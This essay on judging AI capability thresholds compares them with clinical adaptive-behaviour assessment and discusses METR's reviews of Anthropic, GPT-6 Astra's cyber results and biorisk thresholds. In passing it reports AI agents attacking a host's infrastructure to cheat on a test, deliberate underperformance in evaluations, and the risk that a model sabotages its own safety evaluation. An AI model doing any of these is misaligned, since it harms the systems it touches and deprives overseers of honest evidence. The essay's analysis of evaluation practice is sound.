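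In November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, objected to the whole approach in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He described Anthropic's risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", with the company gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel. Mowshowitz thought this usually produced good decisions, but not on automated research, where Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold a few days after METR published evidence that research at the company was speeding up. Zinner's report a day later, that Anthropic considered the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, may mean the company was separating this model's abilities from the direction of its research as a whole.

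Anthropic's explanation is believable. An experienced manager can often tell that a new employee isn't ready to run a project long before they can prove it with numbers. A test with a clear answer would also tend to miss the weaknesses that staff named, because its designers have already decided what matters and how to recognise success. Clinicians, too, rely on judgement to make a diagnosis.

But a clinician keeps a file, so another psychologist can read the ratings, check them against the norms, phone the informants and disagree. Outsiders can't check the Responsible Scaling Officer's impression this way, and a company that had hardly looked at its model could publish much the same paragraph. The method is therefore tolerable only while the people using it are careful, and a developer that wanted to go ahead could easily use it to justify doing so. Mowshowitz's complaint about the method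 holds even if Anthropic was right about every model.

Part of the difficulty is also avoidable. An interviewer could ask, "Of the last ten week-long tasks you gave the model, how many did it finish without your stepping in?" instead of asking whether the model could stand in for a junior researcher. The new question is closer to a Vineland item, and eighteen people could answer it in an afternoon. A reader would learn more from the total than from three stories about failures.

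### METR as a second informant

METR has served as Anthropic's main outside assessor, so its reports are the closest thing to a teacher's rating alongside a parent's. Its work also covers other companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first report on frontier risks drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on private information about how those companies use them.

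However, it has often had little time to assess individual models. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. Anthropic also supplied the scores and the questionnaire answers, so much of what METR could report was what Anthropic had told it.

The terms also gave Anthropic some control over the text. METR worked without pay and drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under stricter terms. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

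METR (2026) was careful to state that its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Readers could easily miss such limits. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model remained well below the company's human engineers and that METR's testing was consistent with this. The testing was consistent with it, but METR had also been unable to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

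Evaluators' access improved in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six team members equipment and a place to work, and kept the right to redact sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company can no longer veto their conclusions.

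The first large result came three weeks later, from METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, which it used mostly to analyse data. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal figures on computing, staffing and performance, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

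In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. METR could still list what it had been unable to discuss. Readers can learn a lot from the report if they trust METR, but they cannot check much of the reasoning themselves.

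The access still revealed something the public could not see. In August, Anthropic had stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. The public statement wasn't false, but it didn't convey how close the estimate was to two or that the real figure might be higher.

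Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that its staff have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR has disclosed these ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it needs Anthropic's consent, data and office passes to do this work.

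Gyges is right about the access, and this is the most serious limit. The social ties matter less than the comparison with accountants implies, because METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR rejected the reasoning in the February risk report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold that the company believed they had not. An informant can be close to the subject, as parents are, but METR also has to act as the clinician, who weighs everyone's reports and should be independent of the people who give them.

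### Who gains from which answer

Clinicians ask what each informant stands to gain, and with AI the answer depends on what the trigger is for.

| Use of the trigger | Who gains from a high reading | Who gains from a low reading |
|---|---|---|
| contract that ends an investor's rights at AGI | the developer | the investor |
| safety framework that requires costly safeguards | mainly competitors and people who want more caution | the developer |
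| public declaration of AGI | the developer and its suppliers | mainly competitors |

A company can want a high capability rating for its publicity and a low one for its safety framework at the same time. Employees who own shares may want the model to look impressive, while a researcher who fears being replaced, or who doesn't want new safeguards to slow down a project, may prefer to find fault with it.

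An informant is most believable when the report goes against their interest. Others can usually accept a developer's statement that its model has crossed a safety threshold, but they need to see evidence if the developer says it has not. The incentives were reversed under the old agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. A statement that AGI had arrived would therefore have been weak evidence from OpenAI but nearly conclusive from Microsoft.

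The parties to a contract can check each other, because each can question the informants the other brings. A developer or customer can also keep transcripts of everything a model did, a kind of record clinicians never have, so the parties need not rely on memory. They could draw 200 jobs at random from the transcripts and have two reviewers, one chosen by each side, judge every job without seeing the other's verdict. A third reviewer could decide the cases where they disagree. The developer would have to agree in advance to keep all the transcripts, because otherwise it could discard the unfavorable ones.

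Under those conditions, informants can be reliable and fair enough for premise 3, at least in a contract between two well-informed parties. Safety frameworks don't yet meet those conditions. The developer employs most of the informants, holds the transcripts and decides how much of an outside assessor's evidence the public may read. The people the threshold is supposed to protect have no informant of their own.

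## Best performance and narrow dangerous abilities

Even an honest informant with complete transcripts can report only what a model usually does. Premise 4 of the proposal is that a model's usual behavior is a good guide to the value or danger at stake. This works for clinicians, who want to fit support to ordinary life. A man who takes his heart tablets on two days out of seven needs someone to remind him, even if he once managed a whole month by himself. But someone assessing the safety of an AI model would care most about its best performance, even if that performance is rare.

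### The argument from best performance

The argument against premise 4 has three steps:

1. Capability thresholds exist to prevent catastrophes.
2. One success by one user can be enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. Safeguards should therefore depend on the most a model can do for a determined user, even if it usually fails.

An office would have no use for a model that succeeded once in 1,000 attempts. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 is

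1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%.

Making many attempts works best where success is easy to recognise. Someone attacking a computer knows at once whether they have got in, so failed attempts waste only time and money. A biologist may need weeks in the lab to test one design, and will run out of money long before testing 5,000.

Two hypothetical models show how a trigger based on everyday work could fail. Suppose a framework requires strict safeguards once a model can do half of ordinary office jobs.

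| Model | Office jobs completed | Dangerous ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10% | can design a weapon | no strict safeguards |
| Clerk | 85% | none | strict safeguards |

Both results are wrong, but the mistake about Specialist is much worse because leaving out safeguards it needs could lead to deaths. Unnecessary safeguards on Clerk would annoy its users and cost its developer money.

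Dangerous and ordinary abilities probably rise together on the whole, because designing a weapon takes reading, planning and calculation, which are also useful in an office. That doesn't make Specialist unrealistic. IQ and adaptive behaviour also rise together, but an IQ score is still a poor guide to how well a particular person manages everyday life.

Developers can also train a model for some abilities and not others. Anthropic did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity, found it significantly less capable at it than Claude Mythos 5, and gave it lighter safeguards. Sonnet 5 is a fairly close real example of Clerk, though it isn't harmless. Anthropic was unsure how much the model could speed up weapons work by people who already had the expertise. GPT-6 Astra is the nearest real example of Specialist, although it is far better at ordinary work than Specialist is.

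### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was there, the first of its models to be so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

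- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks from them, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and checks how far it gets towards an attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have remembered some old flaws from its training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built another version from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on these too, and it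 also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts also set Astra to attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

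Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. Astra succeeded on 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts may have gotten different results because they used a looser definition of "hardened", or because Astra did better with more time and helpers. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't cancel its successes in OpenAI's if the question is the most a model can do. But they raise some doubt about whether Astra can attack "many" such systems, since OpenAI's public account of its expert tests covers only one browser and one operating system. When deciding on safeguards, OpenAI was probably right to assume that a model that could break into both could break into others.

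The scoring also favoured best performance. On ExploitBench, a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program. On Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The average would matter more to a firm that wanted a reliable security tester, but a bank worried about being attacked would care more that Astra solved nine of the scenarios at all.

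A measure of general everyday work would not have settled any of this. Astra failed almost four in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Astra also came last of five models on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-type knowledge work. Anthropic is a competitor and published the comparison two months after Astra's release, but nothing in the comparison suggests that Astra can break into a well-defended browser.

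A trigger set at completing half of the freelance projects would have missed Astra. A trigger at 15% would have included it, but nobody would have had reason to choose 15% without already knowing about Astra's other abilities. One general score also can't support several decisions. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, at the lower High level in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, and each rating requires different safeguards.

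Much of the trouble comes from the word "general". If a security firm recorded every flaw that Astra found for its clients, the record would be excellent evidence for OpenAI's first condition. The browser test lasted 41 hours and was close to real work, since companies pay researchers to look for flaws in the same way. Sustained work can therefore be good evidence of danger if it is the dangerous kind of work and the assessor counts the best result.

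### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance. Testers may write better prompts, supply tools, allow more time or attempts, or train the model further. An IQ examiner similarly tries to draw out a person's best performance. If Astra's testers had stopped after 24 hours, they would have recorded that it could not break into the browser.

Weak prompting can make a model do badly. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

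Missing tools can have a larger effect. Two memory features nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a tester who saw only the lower score would have blamed the model's reasoning for what was mostly a memory problem.

A model may also hold back because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. It answered 63% correctly, well below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 that the model held back and 6 wrong ones. Leaving out the 16 gives

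38 / 44 ≈ 86%,

so Astra beats the experts' figure under either adjustment and misses it only on the raw score. The questions it held back on may have been harder than the rest, so 86% could be too high.

Testers can keep refusals from hiding a model's abilities by using a version that wasn't trained to refuse, which developers call "helpful-only". For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI ran both versions of Astra on tests such as predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect and OpenAI's provisional threshold was 0.60. Refusals therefore don't explain the low score, which makes it more likely that Astra lacks the ability. But models can also underperform on purpose, just as people can feign adaptive deficits, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model lacks an ability.

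Best performance is difficult to use as a threshold because it has no obvious limit. OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound", because longer runs, further training or different software might improve them. If a threshold depended on the best performance anyone could ever get from a model, no developer could show that its model was below it. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic dealt with this by asking testers to match the effort that likely adversaries would make. This is sensible, but a lone amateur and a government would make very different efforts. A framework could specify the amount of effort, for example six weeks' work by five specialists, and require new tests when methods improve.

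### Standing in for a scarce expert

Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model meets this threshold if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic asks whether a model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would need. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets CB-2 if the team could use it to complete the whole project, from design to release, without the world-leading specialist they would otherwise have had to recruit.

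Like an adaptive criterion, this wording concerns a job instead of a test score, and it specifies which human to compare the model with and what help is available. But it doesn't require the model to do the job reliably, or ever to have done it. The wording may also be too narrow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that it covers only whether AI can replace scarce expertise and excludes other routes to a new weapon. For instance, a model might help a team avoid the step that needed a specialist.

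Anthropic has found CB-2 increasingly hard to rule out. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September it held the same view of Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty".

The evidence for Mythos 5.2, in November, included trials that gave people 16 hours for a demanding project with the model's help. One project involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. If 16 hours is two working days, people worked about seven times as fast with the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was or how much a technical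 detail mattered.

The model was therefore a very fast assistant with poor judgement. Whether this keeps it safely below CB-2 depends on how often a team could work around its mistakes. A weapons project has many steps, so one lucky answer isn't enough, which is a real weakness in the argument from best performance. OpenAI similarly thinks novices would need repeated, tailored help. If a project has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is only 12%. But if the team notices every mistake and can try each step up to three times, the chance rises to about 98%. The model's reliability then matters much less than whether people can tell when it is wrong. Mythos 5.2's errors of judgement were subtle, which probably makes them harder for a team to correct.

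The trials were also small. If 16 people had worked separately and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%, because at that rate all 16 would fail about 5% of the time. But participants worked in teams, so there were fewer independent attempts. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's case for the previous model also rested on that model's failure to give good strategic and technical guidance in exercises with people. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but doubted that this method would show when a model was about to cross that threshold.

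Anthropic has partly allowed for this by adding safeguards before it judges that a model has crossed the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company did this for Mythos 5, and proposes formal warning levels below CB-2, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in making a weapon. An assessor could apply these levels without deciding whether the model had entirely replaced a specialist.

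### What everyday use reveals

Supporters of premise 4 can reasonably reply that a few testers will miss things that millions of users find. If an ability shows up once in 10,000 uses, a test with 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while ten million ordinary uses would reveal it about 1,000 times. Users also try problems that no tester thought of and write software that gets more out of the model.

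Real use has revealed things about biological risk that a benchmark couldn't. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a report on five cases of misuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says that scientists in these cases used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. The cases are valuable evidence about who seeks such help and what they ask for, but weaker evidence about the model's ability, because a scientist can ask Claude for help with a dangerous experiment and get an answer that wouldn't work.

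The reply holds for abilities that many people want, can recognise and have no reason to hide, such as writing software or analysing a spreadsheet. It is much less convincing for weapons. Anyone who discovers that a model can help them make one will probably keep quiet, and if they have stolen the model, the developer won't have the transcripts.

The public also often uses a restricted version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. A year of harmless public use of Fable would mainly show that the safeguards worked, not what a thief could do with the model after removing them.

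Everyday use can therefore give a developer good reason to raise its estimate of a danger, but little reason to lower it if no problems appear.

### When typical performance matters

Some dangers depend on what a model tends to do. OpenAI worries about criminals using Astra, but also about Astra attacking something unprompted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test with very hard tasks, where attacking the surrounding infrastructure was a tempting way to cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A test of best performance would have made Astra look more dangerous, because it is much better at such attacks.

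Even for this kind of danger, an average can mislead. If a model attacked something unprompted once in a million tasks, nearly every user would truthfully report that it behaved well, but a company running ten million tasks would face about ten attacks. An assessor needs to count rare failures and rate their severity, as well as describe the model's typical behavior.

Typical performance is usually a good guide to economic value, because failures at work cost money. A payroll system that pays most people correctly is worth much less than one that pays everyone correctly. Research can be an exception. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A model that solved such a problem only once in 1,000 attempts could still be worth a great deal if physicists had a cheap way to identify the correct answer.

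Premise 4 therefore holds for most contracts about replacing workers, and partly holds for thresholds about models acting without permission. It fails for thresholds about weapons and cyberattacks, where assessors should test the specific dangerous ability and try hard to get the model to succeed.

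## Whether the evidence arrives in time

Clinicians can take months over an assessment because the people they assess change slowly. If Marta's sister accurately describes how Marta managed last winter, it will probably still be true next winter. The trial version of the Vineland rates people's work only after three months in a job, which is a small part of a working life. Premise 5 is that such evidence would also arrive early enough to act on when the worker is an AI model.

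### How far AI moves during a trial

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The releases were 84 and 69 days apart, both less than three months. An assessor who started a three-month trial of Mythos 5 on its release day would have finished eight days after Mythos 5.1 came out.

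Each new model also tends to be much more capable. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so during a trial they grow by a factor of

2^(length of the trial in months / 3.6).

The table starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon for a public model in November.

| Length of trial | Growth in time horizon | Newest model's horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| two weeks | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
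| three months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| six months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| one year | 10 times | 272 hours |

Horizons are measured on tests, and success at everyday work may grow faster or slower than horizons do. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index also rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

A company could allow for the delay by setting its trigger lower. Suppose it wants strict safeguards in place before models reach a horizon of two working months, about 320 hours. If the trial takes six months and the safeguards take another two, horizons will grow by a factor of 4.7 in the meantime, so the trigger should be about 69 hours. This works only while the trend holds. If horizons started doubling every two months, they would grow by a factor of 16 in those eight months, and the trigger would have to be 20 hours, which public models have already passed.

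An assessor can save some time because a model, unlike a person, can do many jobs at once. Two hundred copies, each doing a week-long job, would produce nearly four years of work in a week. But however many copies run, the assessor still has to wait to see whether a client comes back the next year, or whether the model's code causes trouble six months later.

Late evidence is also more useful when it shows that a model has reached a threshold than when it shows that a model is still below it. Suppose the threshold is completing half of a set of jobs. If a trial finds that June's model completed 60%, the result still matters in December, because newer models can usually do at least as much. A result of 40% would be weak evidence about December's model. Safety frameworks rely mostly on findings that a model is still below the threshold, the kind that goes out of date.

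### Using a model before assessing it

A model has a record of everyday work only after it has been put to use, but for some dangers the assessment was supposed to inform the decision to use it. Keeping the model inside the company doesn't solve this. According to Anthropic's policy, the near-term danger of sabotage is likely to be greatest with systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, because such a system could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence about its own safety. A model on trial as a research engineer might even write part of the software that assesses it.

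Internal use can begin long before a model's public release. METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before its release. If a danger arises inside the company, the company therefore needs the evidence before internal use begins, when no record of everyday work exists.

Clinicians deal with a similar problem by increasing independence gradually. A man who wants to leave a group home might spend a few weekends in a flat with staff next door before getting a tenancy. A company could likewise start a model on small jobs, without access to the code that trains its successors, and widen its access as the record grows. This is sensible, but the early record would mostly show how the model behaves when it can't do much damage.

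### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator changes after the event it is supposed to reveal. Unemployment usually lags a recession because firms lose sales before they lay people off. Applications for building permits are a leading indicator, since they often fall before a recession begins. A record of completed work is a lagging indicator of what a model can do, because the model had the ability before it finished the work.

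Benchmark trends are also a delayed measure of research speed, because researchers have to build a model before anyone can test it. Variation between models makes a change in pace harder to detect. Suppose a capability index normally rises 10 points a year, and individual models vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. If research doubles its pace in January, the index will be only 2.5 points above the old trend by April, which could easily be chance. On average, a single model won't score 6 points, or two standard deviations, above the old trend until about seven months after the change.

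Anthropic has nevertheless used the overall pace of progress to judge whether its models had reached the automated research threshold. This test can rule the threshold out, because AI cannot have doubled progress in the sense the policy requires if progress has not doubled. A doubling would be inconclusive, since extra computers or staff could have caused it. The test's weakness is that the index may look normal for months after research has sped up.

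The index can also look normal because it omits some models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Outsiders who rely on public models therefore get the evidence later than the company does.

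In May, METR had asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators. It also objected that Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. By the autumn, this possibility was the main issue.

### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page document covers February to July, and in it Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems.

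According to Zinner, the public claim that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2 drew on leading indicators. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had other causes, but thought its models had since become a key factor in keeping up the faster pace. In its 1 September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again called the risk low and said the model's effect on research was in line with current trends.

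As Brinsa recounts, METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In the policy's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a factor of 1.97 means

9^1.97 ≈ 76,

compared with 81 for a full doubling. No available measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these.

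In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The disagreement was therefore fairly small, but an early warning loses much of its value if a company waits until it is sure.

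METR's review came in November, 113 days after the July date it covered, even though METR had staff on site and access to private data. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have roughly doubled in that time.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR published its separate study of acceleration on the same day. It drew on the interviews, the staffing figures, and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. While the study was under way, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly urged the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

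METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| the same analysis with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

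The 1.4 is the hardest of these to reconcile with METR's conclusion. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest, so research that depends on judgement may have sped up less. METR thought the evidence it could not publish was more informative than the index, so it may reasonably be more confident than a reader.

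The cause of the acceleration also matters under the policy. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computers for experiments, and that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has every reason to buy more of them. One model that Tadepalli uses makes software progress proportional to

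labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45.

If labour and computers both quadruple, progress also quadruples, or doubles twice. Labour accounts for 1.1 of those doublings and computers for 0.9. Counting the extra computers separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Anthropic was certainly buying computers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, though much of that will serve customers. But the objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for applying the threshold, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and 40% could be substantial. If Anthropic bought the computers because AI had produced more ideas to test, AI also caused some of their effect.

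### The prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its clearest statements about the threshold appeared in the prospectus, which describes the company and its risks for investors. Zinner compared the versions.

| Date | What the prospectus said about acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
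| 2 November | it had already failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration |
| 10 November | it had determined that it had met the threshold |

The last version is the second amendment to the filing, Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*. As Zinner quotes it, Anthropic made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each.

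Companies can be liable to investors for leaving serious risks out of a prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to mention the threshold promptly. It may have had a commercial reason too, since some investors would like to hear that AI is speeding up the company's research. That makes the admission somewhat less believable than one purely against the developer's interest.

The determination came only 70 days after the Mythos 5.1 system card, so a six-month trial that began with Mythos 5.1 would have been less than 40% complete by then.

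### One model and a whole company

The day before the determination, the Mythos 5.2 system card said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the system card's is about a single model and the determination is about where the company's research is going. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so it did not meet the threshold's replacement test. The acceleration test concerns the pace of progress from model to model, and a company can meet it by expecting that pace to double.

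METR also kept the two questions separate. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, it referred readers who wanted the broader picture to its study of the company.

The explanation is sound, but it exposes a weakness in reporting on the threshold one model at a time. Suppose four successive models each make research 20% faster than the one before. Together they more than double the pace, since

1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07,

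but each system card could truthfully say that its own model had not doubled anything. Mowshowitz was less patient, and headed this part of a review of the system card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

Anthropic allowed expectations to count, so it didn't have to wait for a lagging indicator, but outsiders have little to check. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

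Forecasts can also be too low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A trigger based on those forecasts would not have gone off.

### Whether everyday work gave earlier warning

The case also gives an argument for watching everyday work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, and thinks, based on the public version, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

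The reasoning has two steps. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. In the policy's example each improves threefold in a normal year, and a doubled pace means an 81-fold improvement overall. If computing power still grows only threefold, software has to improve by

81 / 3 = 27 = 3³,

which is three normal years of software progress in one. Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computers for their experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers follows its usual course, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find.

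The same arithmetic shows what happens on the way there:

| Effective research labour | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

If this is roughly right, AI could quadruple a research team's output while speeding up overall progress by only 50%, well short of the threshold. A good record of everyday research would then show the change before the index did, although it would still lag behind the abilities of any one model. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which fits the middle row. People are poor judges of their own speed, so the match may be a coincidence, but a count of completed research projects could have tested their estimate.

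Anthropic could keep such a count. In September, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company had proposed measures for this purpose. Under its policy, the company also plans an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development work, as one of the measures for the automated research threshold. Those logs would be an excellent record of what the models do from day to day, but they would be more useful if they were complete before the company reached the threshold. The company also suggests in the policy that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

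### Late evidence in a contract

A trigger that comes too late to start safeguards, which can't take effect retroactively, may still work well in a contract, because the parties can apply the finding to an earlier date. Suppose a developer pays an investor $2 billion a quarter until AGI, and in October a panel decides that AGI arrived in January. If the parties have put the disputed payments in a separate account, the developer gets back three quarters' worth, or $6 billion.

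The speed of new releases also matters less here. The parties can keep a copy of the model that one of them says was AGI, together with its software, and spend a year giving it real work. Unlike a person, it will be just as capable at the end of the year as it was at the start. Newer models don't make the result invalid, because the question under the contract is whether this one qualified.

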